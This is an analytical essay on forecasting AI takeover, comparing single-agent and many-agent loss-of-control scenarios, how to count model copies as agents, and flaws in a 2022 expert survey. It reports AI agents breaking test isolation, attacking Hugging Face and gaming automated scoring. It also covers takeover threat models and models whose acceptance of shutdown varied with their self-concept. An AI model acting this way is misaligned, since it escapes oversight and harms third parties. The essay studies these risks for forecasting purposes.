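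| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | A trading agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so mislead other traders |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group | A model rewrote news articles repeatedly, and its correct answers about their contents fell from 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth version |
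| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour agents with undesirable traits | Over simulated generations, one company's agents kept cooperating while another's cooperated less and less |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in a feedback loop | Trading algorithms contributed to the 2010 flash crash |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or they make threats that nobody can withdraw | The Soviet Union built a system to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders could not order one |
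| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has | Moderation programs might together shift users' political views, though this is hypothetical |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new opportunities for attackers | One manipulated image could spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents |

Several of these factors reappear in the larger scenarios. The production web is a conflict over shared resources in which competition selects the fastest producers. The flash war depends on threats that nobody withdraws in time, and Christiano's chain of failures would spread through a network. The patchwork is a case of emergent agency, the factor with the least support. Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. Their examples of the other factors show that the mechanisms exist,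 but harms such as higher petrol prices are far smaller than an existential catastrophe.

### Comparing the scenarios

| Scenario | Does any agent need to be misaligned? | Does any agent need to be dominant? | Is there a moment at which people lose control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the latest when it gains a decisive strategic advantage |
| Comprehensive AI services | No | No | The model does not include a loss of control |
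| Easily measured goals | Yes, because systems pursue the measure and not what people meant by it | No | No |
| Influence-seeking systems | Yes, many of them | No | Usually, when failures start to spread; the bloodless version may have no obvious moment |
| Production web | Disputed; fierce competition might be enough | No | No, people realize too late |
| Flash war | No, a malfunction is enough | No | Yes, when the false alarm leads to retaliation |
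| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | No, though a critical event may complete the process |
| Patchwork AGI | No | No | Not necessarily; the capability itself may arrive slowly or suddenly |

Only the single-agent scenario needs a dominant system, so evidence that no AI company will pull far ahead of the others counts against only that row of the table. Evidence about alignment affects more rows. If researchers learned to give every system exactly the goals its developers intended, that would largely rule out the scenarios of the single agent, easily measured goals and influence-seeking systems, but a flash war and gradual disempowerment would still be possible.

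The last column shows why it is difficult to ask experts about dates. Two experts could expect the same gradual decline and still disagree about whether people will have lost control by 2050. One might date the loss from the year when most companies no longer had human managers, and the other from the year when governments could no longer shut those companies down. A question about a gradual scenario therefore needs an observable threshold, such as whether any government could still switch off the AI systems on which its economy depends.

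### Scenarios that follow one another

Some rows of the table are compatible with each other. Comprehensive services and patchwork AGI describe how AI could become capable, and either could come before almost any of the catastrophes. For example, an expert can accept Drexler's model and also expect a single agent to take over later.

A world of many agents can turn into a world with one dominant agent, as in the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues. Critch's fast story ends with three organizations fortifying their shares of the planet in case of a future war, which one of them could win. One orchestrator with its own goals could also come to direct a patchwork of agents. In each case there would be many agents for most of the story, so an observer at that stage might wrongly rule out the single-agent scenario.

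A single agent can also take over after people have gradually lost control. An agent needs less power to gain a decisive strategic advantage when its opposition is weaker. One that had no chance against armies and companies run by humans might succeed once AI systems ran both and few people understood how they worked. The critical event at the end of Chin's gradual path could be such a takeover. Christiano also expected that the slow failure he described could turn into a rapid and total loss of control if influence-seeking systems had become established. In a later discussion, he added that the slow phase might look quite brief to an onlooker.

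The speed of takeoff also affects which row a future belongs in. Christiano assumed that AI would be in fairly wide use before it became dangerous. He wrote that with a fast enough takeoff, his expectations would look more like the usual picture of one powerful system, because the same problems would develop inside a single laboratory. Some futures have mixed outcomes. One reader of his post imagined AI systems seizing the United States and China while Japan's AI systems remained under human control.

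Estimates go wrong if they treat such scenarios as mutually exclusive. Suppose an expert imagines 1,000 equally likely futures. People gradually lose control in 60 of them, a single agent takes permanent control in 40, and both happen in 25. Adding the two probabilities gives a total risk of 10 percent, but only 75 futures contain at least one of these events, so the correct total is 7.5 percent.

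Asking the expert to divide the risk into shares causes a different problem. A single agent takes control in 40 of the 75 bad futures, or 53 percent. But if the shares must add up to 100 percent, the expert has to assign each of the 25 mixed futures to one scenario. Assigning them all to gradual loss leaves the single agent with 15 futures, or 20 percent. The expert's beliefs haven't changed, but a reader would conclude from the 20 percent figure that the single agent was a minor concern.

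Treating the scenarios as mutually exclusive can even lead an expert to update in the wrong direction on new evidence. In the same example, a single agent takes control in about 42 percent of the futures with a gradual loss of control, but in only 1.6 percent of the others. Signs of a gradual loss should therefore make this expert much more worried about a single agent, whereas an expert who thought only one of the scenarios could come true would become less worried.

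One reasonable way to handle the overlap is to have experts estimate the probability of each scenario separately, and the probability that both occur. Another is to include a rule in the question for sorting mixed futures, such as counting only the event that first made it impossible for people to recover. Under this rule, a single agent's takeover of an already helpless society would count as gradual loss. That is sensible for someone deciding when to intervene, but misleading for someone who wants to know whether one agent will end up in charge.

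A question about many agents can follow the wording of the one about a single agent: "By the end of 2050, will people have permanently lost control of humanity's future to AI systems, with no single system able to overcome all the others?" A flash war that kills everyone needs a separate question, because no AI system ends up in control. The date also matters. If many systems share control in 2050 and one of them defeats the rest in 2055, the answer to the many-agent question is yes, and the answer to the single-agent question is no for 2050 but yes for 2060.

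## Deciding when many copies count as one agent

Suppose ten thousand copies of one model took control of the world together. Two experts who disagree about whether the copies count as one agent or ten thousand could imagine the same future and still give different probabilities for the single-agent scenario. This problem arises because AI systems are software, which is easy to duplicate. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can spread the cost of training a model over millions of running copies.

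People are usually easy to count, since each has one body, one memory and one life. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on the individuality of AI systems, suggests that plants are a better comparison for these systems. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees in Utah, all growing from one root system. Cutting down one trunk leaves the others standing, yet by some estimates the grove is the largest single organism on Earth.

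*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews several candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers has considered for the individual in an AI system. One is the model, but a model does not change during a conversation as its running copies do. Another is the copy running on a particular machine, but a conversation can move between machines, and one chip can handle many conversations at once. A third is a running copy identified by its software, wherever it runs, which avoids that problem, but a service may switch models halfway through a conversation. Chalmers therefore proposes the *thread*, a series of running copies in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

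The single-agent scenario depends on whether any other AI system could stop the one taking over, so the important question about copies is whether they could end up opposing each other. A thread is a sensible unit for asking where a mind might be, but estimating this scenario requires a different unit.

### Five tests

The easiest test is whether the copies have the same *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Copies with the same weights share flaws, and their developer can retrain them all together. But they do not necessarily have the same goal. For example, two copies could negotiate a house sale, one for the buyer and one for the seller.

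The second test is whether the copies have the same goals. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law should draw the boundaries between AI agents according to their goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is satisfied whenever either gets what she wants, Anna will happily take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

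This test requires care with the word "my". Two copies that each want "my task to succeed" have goals that sound identical, but each would sacrifice the other's task for its own. Two copies that both want a particular factory built do share a goal, because they want the same outcome.

Training may affect which kind of goal a copy has. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five openly available models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Some versions learned to identify with their weights, others with their goal, their preferences or the process currently running. The dialogues did not express any wishes or tell the models how to act. Before this training, fewer than 1 percent of answers identified an identical copy as "me". Afterwards the figure was 70 percent for versions that identified with their weights, 80 percent for those trained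 on their goal, 83 percent for those trained on their preferences and zero for those trained on the running process.

The training also changed how the models responded to a proposal to shut them down and give their work to an identical copy. Versions that identified with their goal approved 95 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the original models. Those that identified with their weights approved 74 percent of the time if the replacement was identical, but 18 percent if it was an unrelated system. An agent that accepts being switched off may therefore be obedient, or it may expect its copy to carry on. The models chose between options in written scenarios, so the experiment is weak evidence about what working agents would do.

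The third test is whether the copies share memory or can communicate. Copies that can exchange messages can divide up work and keep their stories consistent. In the alternative ending of the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, researchers expose Agent-4 by cutting the links between its copies, even though the copies don't change sides.

But copies can coordinate without communicating. *The Pando Problem* explains that a system that expects a similar system to act in a certain way can treat that as evidence of how it will act itself. Two copies in separate buildings might therefore arrive at the same plan. They might also make the same mistake at the same moment, which could do great damage even without a plan.

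The fourth test is central direction, meaning that one part assigns the work and the others carry it out. It is fairly easy to observe, but the part giving the orders may have no way to enforce them.

The last test is whether the parts could bargain with or betray one another. A part bargains when it helps only in return for something, and it betrays the others when it abandons them because that serves its own goals better. Parts with the same goal have no reason to do either, though they may still disagree about methods or get in each other's way.

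This fifth test should decide whether the copies count as one agent in the single-agent scenario, because if members of a group might betray one another, some of them might oppose the rest. People might be able to offer one member a deal, or one member might warn them about the others. The other four tests provide evidence about whether such a betrayal could happen. The main objection is that the fifth test is hard to apply to real systems, because nobody can observe an AI system's goals directly. That is a serious problem for a court, but less so for a forecaster, who can specify the goals in an imagined future.

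### Hard cases

| Case | Same weights? | Same goals? | Shared memory or communication? | Central direction? | Could they bargain or betray? | Count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model serving millions of unconnected users | Yes | Usually not, since each copy works for its own user | No | No | Yes | Many agents |
| Copies working on one project | Yes | Usually | Yes | Often | Usually not | One agent |
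| Different models from one developer | No | Possibly | Depends on how the developer uses them | Depends on how the developer uses them | Yes, unless their goals match | Usually several agents |
| Rival developers' models that collude | No | No | Usually | Usually not | Yes | Several agents |
| One agent directing many lesser ones | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | Only if the lesser agents can refuse orders | One agent with subordinates |

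The copies serving millions of unconnected users could come to count as one agent without anyone noticing. This would happen if training had given the model a hidden long-term goal, such as spreading its own influence, because every copy would have that goal whichever user it was serving. The copies would then pass the fifth test even though they had never exchanged a message. An expert who thinks this likely should give the single-agent scenario a higher probability than one who thinks each copy's goals are limited to its current conversation.

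Copies working on one project may start with the same goal, but if each keeps its own memory for months and is rewarded for its own results, their goals could drift apart. Experts who treat the copies as one agent in their estimates assume that this drift will not happen, or that it will not matter before the copies have taken control.

Different models from one developer often learn from similar data and methods, so their goals may be alike. But they can still work against each other, as Agent-3 and Agent-4 do in the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues. Rivals can also become one agent. In the same story, Agent-5 and the Chinese system count as two agents as long as either could break their deal, but their successor, Consensus-1, counts as one if it has a single set of goals.

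Arbel and colleagues describe a mixed group that is harder to count. In their story, set in 2030, a home assistant tries to improve a slow internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap agents. Months later, two FBI agents arrive because something in the group has used a defence contractor's network without permission. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen, and whether the small agents are agents at all or more like limbs.

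If the assistant gives the orders and the others only carry them out, it makes sense to count them as one agent with many subordinates. A dictator needs an army, but people still say that one person rules the country. The single-agent scenario likewise requires one agent to hold the power, not to do all the work. Subordinates count as agents in their own right if they could refuse an order or take over the operation. Arbel and colleagues expect that an AI system managing a business would have good reason to guard against this, because a subordinate with different goals could spend the business's money and computing power on its own projects.

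### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

A real case arose in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It covers six days of work at OpenAI by two members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

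According to METR, the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test's automated scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were trying to get a passing score anyway. The copy of the report published by Redwood Research includes an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scoring and 21 showed a wish to help other agents or the group. AI systems did this analysis and the investigators did not check it in detail, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

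The tests conflict on how many agents took part. About 95 percent of the participants were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting by weights therefore gives two agents, one with far more copies than the other. The participants communicated extensively, which also makes the group look unified.

Central direction was only partial. One coordinator sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work from it, directly or through others. But this coordinator was not one of the main ones in the attack on Hugging Face.

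The agents also behaved in ways that a single agent would have no reason to. One promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to delay, and another agent pressed it to go ahead. A third had proposed a different kind of risky experiment to benefit the group, but cancelled its own attempt because it might have caused the agent to fail its task. Some agents began signing their messages after one accidentally impersonated another. At least one agent recognized the activity as malicious and decided not to take part.

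There is also evidence that the agents shared a goal. They freely passed on discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and Redwood Research reports that they did not seem to free-ride on others' work. Several sacrificed their own chance of success, although some believed they had already lost it. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had included cooperation with other agents in some cases, which may explain some of this behavior.

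On balance, the participants are best described as many agents that cooperated closely. The incident is therefore better evidence about how readily separate agents can form a group than about how a lone agent would behave. An expert who counts copies with the same weights as one agent would conclude nearly the opposite, and might raise their estimate of the single-agent scenario's probability because of the same report.

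Even someone close to the facts can misjudge how many agents are involved. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had read OpenAI's first account before she started. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she recalls assuming that a few agents had acted separately, that one agent had started several others, or that the test itself involved a group. She had not expected 1,200 completely separate agents working in large teams.

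### How the definition changes an estimate

Suppose an expert gives a 6 percent probability to a catastrophe caused by coordinated copies of one model, 1 percent to one caused by a single continuous process, and 3 percent to one caused by different models in conflict. If at most one of these can happen, the total risk is 10 percent. The risk from a single agent is 7 percent if the coordinated copies count as one agent, and 1 percent if they don't.

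An expert who counts only a continuous process as a single agent will report a 1 percent probability for the single-agent scenario and 9 percent for everything else. If the expert also counts coordinated copies as one agent, the figures become 7 and 3 percent. Many agents are nine times as likely as one to cause the catastrophe under the narrow definition but less than half as likely under the broad one, so someone deciding where to spend money on safety could reach opposite conclusions from the same beliefs.

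The fifth test can produce a figure in between. Suppose that in two-thirds of the futures with coordinated copies, no copy would gain by betraying the others. These futures account for 4 of the 6 percentage points, so the single-agent scenario has a probability of 5 percent.

Averaging experts' answers hides differences in the definitions they use. If ten experts all hold these beliefs, but five use the narrow definition and five the broad one, their average answer is 4 percent, which is wrong under both definitions. The survey would also seem to show a sevenfold disagreement about probability, although the experts differ only in which definition they use.

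New evidence can make the confusion worse. If the experts learned that copies were better at coordinating than they had thought, they might all raise the 6 percent to 9 percent. Those using the broad definition would raise their single-agent figure from 7 to 10 percent, while those using the narrow one would keep theirs at 1 percent and become more worried about many agents.

### A question that says what it counts

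It is not enough to add the words "including copies" to a survey question, because this would still leave experts to decide what to do about copies that might betray one another, or about different models that share a goal. It is better to ask about the possibilities separately:

> What is the probability that, by the end of 2050, people will have permanently lost control of humanity's future to AI in each of the following ways? Each case describes the moment when people could no longer regain control, regardless of which company built the AI or whether the processes run the same model. (1) One running process, acting on goals its developers did not intend, could overcome all opposition, either alone or by using lesser systems that could not refuse its orders. (2) A group of processes, acting on goals their developers did not intend, could together overcome all opposition. They all wanted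 the same outcome, and none would have gained by betraying the others. (3) People lost control to AI in any other way, for example to systems that cooperated but could have gained by betraying one another, or to systems in conflict.

The three answers cannot overlap, so their sum is the total probability of losing control to AI. The first answer is the probability of the single-agent scenario under the narrow definition, and the sum of the first two is its probability under the fifth test. The question also specifies when to count the agents, because their number can change later.

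The wording deliberately leaves out weights, but a developer may want to know about them because retraining one model could change every copy of it. A follow-up question can cover how much of the second and third answers comes from futures in which all the processes run the same model.

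## Rating the parts of a scenario: the 2022 survey

To answer a question about losing control of humanity's future, an expert has to judge a whole future at once. Kilian and colleagues instead broke the future of AI into parts, such as the speed of takeoff and the number of organizations that have the technology, and asked people to rate each part on its own. They then used a computer to combine the ratings into four possible futures. One resembles Bostrom's lone superintelligence and another is a network of many agents. Which of these two ranks as the bigger worry depends on how the ratings are combined.

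The survey answers date from 2022. *AI Alternative Futures* (2022), a call for participants, appeared on the online forum LessWrong on 27 April 2022. Kilian and colleagues submitted the first version of their paper that November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the journal *Futures* published the paper in August 2023. They cited Gato, a DeepMind model that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm, as one of the surprising advances. The respondents had not seen agents that could do hours of research or software work alone, and they might answer quite differently today.

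### Who answered and what they rated

Kilian and colleagues recruited widely because they thought the single small group of experts usual in studies of this type would not suit a subject with so much controversy and so little settled knowledge. They approached universities with programmes on AI risk, companies with AI safety teams, organizations that study existential risk, and published researchers. They also advertised on AI alignment forums and at conferences. The survey ended with questions about the respondents' own knowledge, to separate experts from enthusiasts. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge a strong Western bias. People who read alignment forums are also more likely than other AI researchers to know Bostrom's arguments, so the sample can't represent the whole field.

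*AI Alternative Futures* reports receiving 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact. Respondents' comments suggested that impact was harder to judge because it required more speculation. People could fill in two separate short forms and skip any question. The average impact rating for a condition therefore comes from fewer people than the average likelihood rating, and probably from partly different people.

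The survey had 14 dimensions, each with three or four possible conditions:

- Six concerned the technology: capability, takeoff, diffusion, timeline, the type of AI that leads to advanced systems, and what might suddenly speed up progress.
- Three concerned competition and danger: race dynamics, the main class of risk, and the main technical safety problem.
- Five concerned control: safety techniques, international governance, company safety standards, who develops advanced AI first, and in which region.

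Kilian and colleagues say there were 47 conditions, but their results table lists 46, and so does the multiplication they use to count the possible combinations. In a few places they write 42. The discrepancy hardly affects the results, but it is a reason to check the paper's other numbers before relying on them.

Respondents rated likelihood by choosing one of five labels, from highly unlikely to highly likely. The scale came from a risk-management toolkit by MITRE, an American research organization. A worksheet version of *AI Alternative Futures* gives the percentage range for each label: 0–10, 11–40, 41–60, 61–90 and 91–100. These ranges are too wide for rare events, because someone who gave a scenario one chance in ten thousand would have to choose the same label as someone who gave it one chance in ten.

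The impact scale had five labels, from "greatly increase" to "greatly decrease", with "no effect" in the middle. They were easy to misread because the worksheet's instructions describe them as changes in security, while the forum call describes them as changes in risk. A respondent who expected a fast takeoff to be disastrous should choose "greatly decrease" under the first description and "greatly increase" under the second. If some people used the scale the wrong way round, their answers would have pulled the averages towards the middle.

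The published impact scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more disruption. Six conditions matter most for comparing one agent with many.

| Condition | Definition in the study | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Single agent* | | | |
| AGI | A system as capable and general as people in all domains, and able to improve itself | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Fast takeoff | AGI becomes superintelligence within minutes, hours or days | 0.45 | 0.88 |
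| Centralized diffusion | One laboratory or government programme has the system | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| *Many agents* | | | |
| AI ecology | Many interacting systems and agents develop together, up to superhuman ability | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Multipolar diffusion | Leading companies in several countries have similar technology | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Competitive takeoff | Rivals deliberately pursue rapid progress, over months or years | 0.55 | 0.50 |

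Respondents rated every many-agent condition as more likely, but lower in impact, than every single-agent condition. The study is better evidence for this pattern than for any exact number.

It is less clear what respondents had in mind, because the option's wording changed. The term "AI ecology" comes from the published paper. The worksheet called the same option "Human to superhuman level in narrow domains", and *Definitions for Conditions*, a document offered to respondents, called it "High Narrow" and described systems that excel at most tasks but only within their own domains. Both referred to Drexler's model of AI services. A person could think superhuman but specialized AI very likely without expecting a digital ecosystem in which agents adapt to one another. Some of the 0.66 may therefore reflect a belief in specialized tools.

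Other parts of the survey changed too. *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, an earlier call for participants, describes only 13 dimensions and 43 conditions, and a note on it says the survey's author had rewritten some questions after a previous post. The published definition limits a fast takeoff to days at most, but the worksheet allowed months, so someone expecting a three-month takeoff could have chosen either "fast" or "moderate".

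Power-seeking, one of the technical safety risks, scored 0.65 for likelihood and 0.84 for impact. Kilian and colleagues had expected a lower likelihood. They took the result as a sign of growing evidence, such as an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek and learned, without instructions, to hoard objects and build shelters. But the survey's definition described a future in which power-seeking "turns out" to be the most widespread and dangerous problem. An expert who was sure that some AI systems would seek power, but thought ordinary misaligned goals would cause more trouble, could reasonably have given it a low rating.

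### How morphological analysis combines the ratings

Kilian and colleagues based their method on *general morphological analysis*, which the Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed for problems with many parts that are hard to measure. An analyst lists the dimensions of a problem and the conditions each dimension could take. Choosing one condition from every dimension gives one scenario. Two dimensions with four conditions each give 16 scenarios, and four such dimensions give 256. The survey's 14 dimensions give 15,116,544 possible scenarios.

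Fifteen million scenarios are too many to examine one at a time, so the analyst examines pairs of conditions. If two conditions contradict each other, every scenario that contains both is impossible. For example, slow takeoff, which takes decades, does not fit with advanced AI arriving in under 20 years. Ruling out that pair would remove about 1.26 million scenarios, or one in twelve. This step, called *cross-consistency assessment*, is the main strength of the method because it makes people notice contradictions they could miss in a persuasive story.

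The usual method stops at possible and impossible. Kilian and colleagues added scores, in four steps:

1. They paired each condition with the others. AGI with competitive takeoff is one pair.
2. They removed redundant and inconsistent pairs.
3. They averaged the scores of the two conditions. AGI and competitive takeoff had likelihoods of 0.51 and 0.55, so the pair got 0.53.
4. They used a program to sort the pairs into clusters with similar scores, and wrote a story about the future for each cluster.

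The second step may have removed very few pairs. Kilian and colleagues report that 1,120 pairs remained, but 47 conditions form only 1,081 pairs before any are removed. The most likely explanation is that they included three speculative routes to superintelligence from their appendix, such as the internet becoming intelligent without anyone noticing. That would make 49 conditions, which form 1,119 pairs after excluding those from the same dimension, such as fast takeoff with slow takeoff. This total is only one below the reported one, so pairs whose conditions contradict each other in subtler ways probably stayed in.

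The last step grouped the points into clusters with an algorithm called *k-means*. The algorithm places four centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its points. It repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. The researchers chose in advance to make four clusters, so that number is not a finding about the future.

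The program grouped the pairs by their scores, so two pairs with similar likelihood and impact could land in the same cluster even if one made the other less likely to happen. The researchers therefore had to supply the connections between the pairs in a cluster when they wrote the stories.

### One powerful agent and a network of many

The future closest to the single-agent scenario is *Emergence*. It takes place before 2042 in a non-Western country, during an arms race. Advanced AI is so expensive that only major companies and secret government programmes have it, and some of the companies cooperate with the military or come under state ownership. Existing methods keep improving until a *compute overhang*, in which a new algorithm or insight suddenly makes far better use of existing computers, starts a fast takeoff. The main dangers are system failures, power-seeking, and hidden goals that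 training has produced by accident. Kilian and colleagues describe this future as somewhat unlikely, with a very high impact.

The clustering probably paired fast takeoff with an Asian breakthrough because respondents gave both a likelihood of 0.5 or less and an impact above 0.6. This pairing is no reason to think that a fast takeoff is more likely in Asia than in the United States.

*Shadow Intelligent Networks* is the future with many agents. Researchers discover that systems with limited individual abilities can reach general abilities by communicating across a network. The discovery comes in the West, between about 2042 and 2062, while large technology companies dominate the market. The danger is that communities of agents adapt and organize themselves in ways that nobody can control. Kilian and colleagues based this future on Drexler's services model. They say that respondents rated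 it between somewhat and very likely, though the ratings differed widely between its conditions. In the summary beside the text, however, they describe it as moderately likely and low in impact.

The low impact is surprising for a scenario in which people might lose control of a runaway network. It comes from ratings of separate conditions, and no respondent rated the impact of the complete scenario. The same is true of *Emergence*, whose high impact partly reflects what respondents thought of fast takeoff in general.

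The other two futures are less extreme. In *Balancing Act*, countries turn inwards after the COVID-19 pandemic and advanced AI arrives only after about 2062. In *Accelerating Change*, a few powerful corporations compete in a moderately fast takeoff, and society struggles to keep up. The competitive takeoff in the table of scores comes from this future, so not all the many-agent conditions come from *Shadow Intelligent Networks*.

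### Averaging and multiplying the likelihoods

People often rank risks by multiplying likelihood by impact. Kilian and colleagues kept the two scores separate. A reader might combine them to decide which future deserves more attention, but the result would depend on how the reader combined the likelihoods of the three conditions on each side into one number.

A reader could extend the study's treatment of pairs by averaging the ratings for each set of conditions. The single-agent conditions average 0.45 for likelihood and 0.79 for impact, for a product of 0.35. The many-agent conditions average 0.62 and 0.46, for a product of 0.29, so the single agent appears to be the greater concern.

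If the scores are probabilities, however, an average is the wrong way to find the chance that all three conditions hold. Multiplying them is correct if they are *independent*, meaning that learning whether one has happened does not change the probability of the others. On the single-agent side this gives:

0.51 × 0.45 × 0.38 ≈ 0.09

On the many-agent side:

0.66 × 0.66 × 0.55 ≈ 0.24

Multiplying by the same average impacts gives 0.07 for the single agent and 0.11 for many agents. This reverses the order, even though every rating is unchanged.

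| Calculation | Single agent | Many agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Average likelihood × average impact | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Product of likelihoods | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Product of likelihoods × average impact | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Averaging has a serious flaw, because adding a requirement to a scenario can raise its likelihood score. The three single-agent conditions average 0.45, but adding power-seeking, rated 0.65, raises the average to 0.50. A probability cannot rise this way, since every future that meets all four conditions also meets the first three. Even with just two conditions, AGI and competitive takeoff together score 0.53, higher than the 0.51 for AGI alone.

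Multiplication avoids this problem, but it assumes that the conditions are independent, which is a poor assumption here. The study defines fast takeoff as a jump from AGI to superintelligence, so a fast takeoff cannot happen without AGI. The probability of both is therefore the probability of fast takeoff, 0.45, not 0.51 × 0.45 ≈ 0.23. Correcting this raises the single agent's joint probability from 0.09 to 0.17. Weighting by impact gives 0.14, compared with 0.11 for many agents, so the single agent ranks higher again.

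A similar correction would favor the many-agent future. A competitive takeoff needs competitors, and in the study, multipolar diffusion means that rivals have similar technology. If every competitive takeoff were multipolar, the joint probability for many agents would rise to 0.36 and the result with impact to 0.17, putting many agents ahead again. This correction is weaker than the first, because a leading company's rivals could be well behind it, but it is plausible enough to keep the order in doubt.

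Without an assumption about how the conditions are related, the ratings set only loose limits on the joint probability. Three conditions cannot all hold more often than the least likely one, so the joint probability is at most 0.38 for the single agent and 0.55 for many agents. In both cases it could be as low as zero. For example, if AGI happened in 51 of 100 imagined futures and centralized diffusion in 38 of the other 49, the two would never occur together.

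The order therefore depends on the joint probabilities, which the survey did not collect. The average impact is 0.79 for the single agent and 0.46 for many agents, so the single agent ranks higher if its joint probability is more than about 58 percent of the joint probability for many agents. The joint probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.38 for the single agent and from 0 to 0.55 for many agents, so either scenario could rank higher.

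Kilian and colleagues calculated which ratings rose and fell together. A program that groups closely correlated conditions put AGI, fast takeoff, centralized diffusion, an arms race and influence-seeking in one group, and multipolar diffusion in the other. This is some reason to doubt that the conditions are independent. But ratings can be correlated even when the events are not connected. A respondent who tends to choose high labels will rate both rain and drought as likely, and a sample with many such people will show a positive correlation between the two. Some of the correlations are also suspiciously strong. The one between race dynamics and the type of developer was 0.993, where 1 is a perfect match, and opinions about two such different subjects would not normally agree so closely.

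Even the correct joint probability would not be the probability of the single-agent scenario. One laboratory could have an AGI that became superintelligent in a day but did exactly what its developers intended. The scenario can also happen without a fast takeoff or centralized diffusion, as in the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues. The joint probability could therefore be higher or lower than an expert's estimate of the scenario's probability.

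### Why the scores are not probabilities

The calculations above treated the ratings as probabilities to show what would follow, but some sets of ratings sum to more than 1. The ratings for the three kinds of diffusion sum to 1.53. Those for advanced AI arriving within 20 years, in 20 to 40 years and after more than 40 years were 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43, which sum to 1.51. The ratings for the four speeds of takeoff sum to 1.88.

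The scores can be rescaled to sum to 1. Dividing by the totals gives centralized diffusion a probability of 25 percent and fast takeoff 24 percent. This assumes that every respondent overstated every option in the same proportion. A respondent may instead have meant that two options were both plausible, or that both would happen at different times. For example, AI could begin in one laboratory and spread to a few rivals within a year. The instructions encouraged such answers by asking how plausible each condition was, and a condition can be plausible without being probable.

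Impact scores have a different problem, because zero could mean either the best outcome or no effect. "No effect" was the middle label. If the published numbers run evenly from the best outcome to the worst, no effect is 0.5, and AI ecology's 0.32 means that respondents expected it to make the world slightly safer. If zero means no effect, the same score indicates a modest harm. Kilian and colleagues describe low scores as low impact, which fits the second interpretation, but the labels fit the first. The difference matters when multiplying by impact, because under the first interpretation the many-agent average of 0.46 is almost neutral and should not count as nearly half of the maximum harm. A later study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had experts rate severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), so a low score there cannot mean a benefit.

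Rating impact one condition at a time also ignores how the conditions combine. A reader of *Please share your perspectives*, the call for impact ratings, objected that a fast takeoff people had prepared for would look extremely different from one that took them by surprise. The survey's creator agreed. He had started with about six choices for takeoff, including separate ones for controlled and uncontrolled fast takeoff, but cut them to four because there were too many to rank. Fast takeoff's high impact score of 0.88 may therefore hide a large difference between the two kinds.

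An average close to 0.5 is also ambiguous. If 80 people rate fast takeoff, the average is about 0.5 whether all of them choose "even chance" or 40 choose "highly unlikely" and 40 choose "highly likely". The first group is undecided, and good evidence might move all of them the same way, while the second is split between two confident camps, and the average describes nobody's opinion. The likelihoods of 0.51 for AGI and 0.45 for fast takeoff could come from either kind of group, or from a mixture. A count of how many people chose each label would show which, but the results table gives only averages.

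### What the "increased uncertainty" rests on

Kilian and colleagues report "increased uncertainty over the powerful AI agent scenario" in their abstract, but the ratings don't show that experts had become less sure or disagreed more than before. An average rating doesn't measure how unsure each person is or how widely opinions are spread. Respondents also rated the conditions only once, so there is no earlier measurement to show an increase.

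The phrase seems to be based on the low likelihoods that respondents gave to fast takeoff and centralized diffusion. Kilian and colleagues had expected a higher score for fast takeoff, because the best-known arguments about AI risk relied on it. They contrast the results with earlier surveys and writings, where they see more support for a sudden breakthrough by one research group. A more accurate summary would be that respondents rated the conditions for a lone powerful agent as less likely than the researchers had expected. The result is still interesting, especially because the survey recruited some of its respondents on forums where Bostrom's scenario was familiar.

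They go further when they suggest that the low scores show researchers "finding flaws in the standard AI risk arguments". Respondents chose labels and did not give reasons. Some may have rejected the arguments. Others could have accepted that a fast takeoff would be dangerous but rated centralized diffusion low because several companies were building similar models in 2022.

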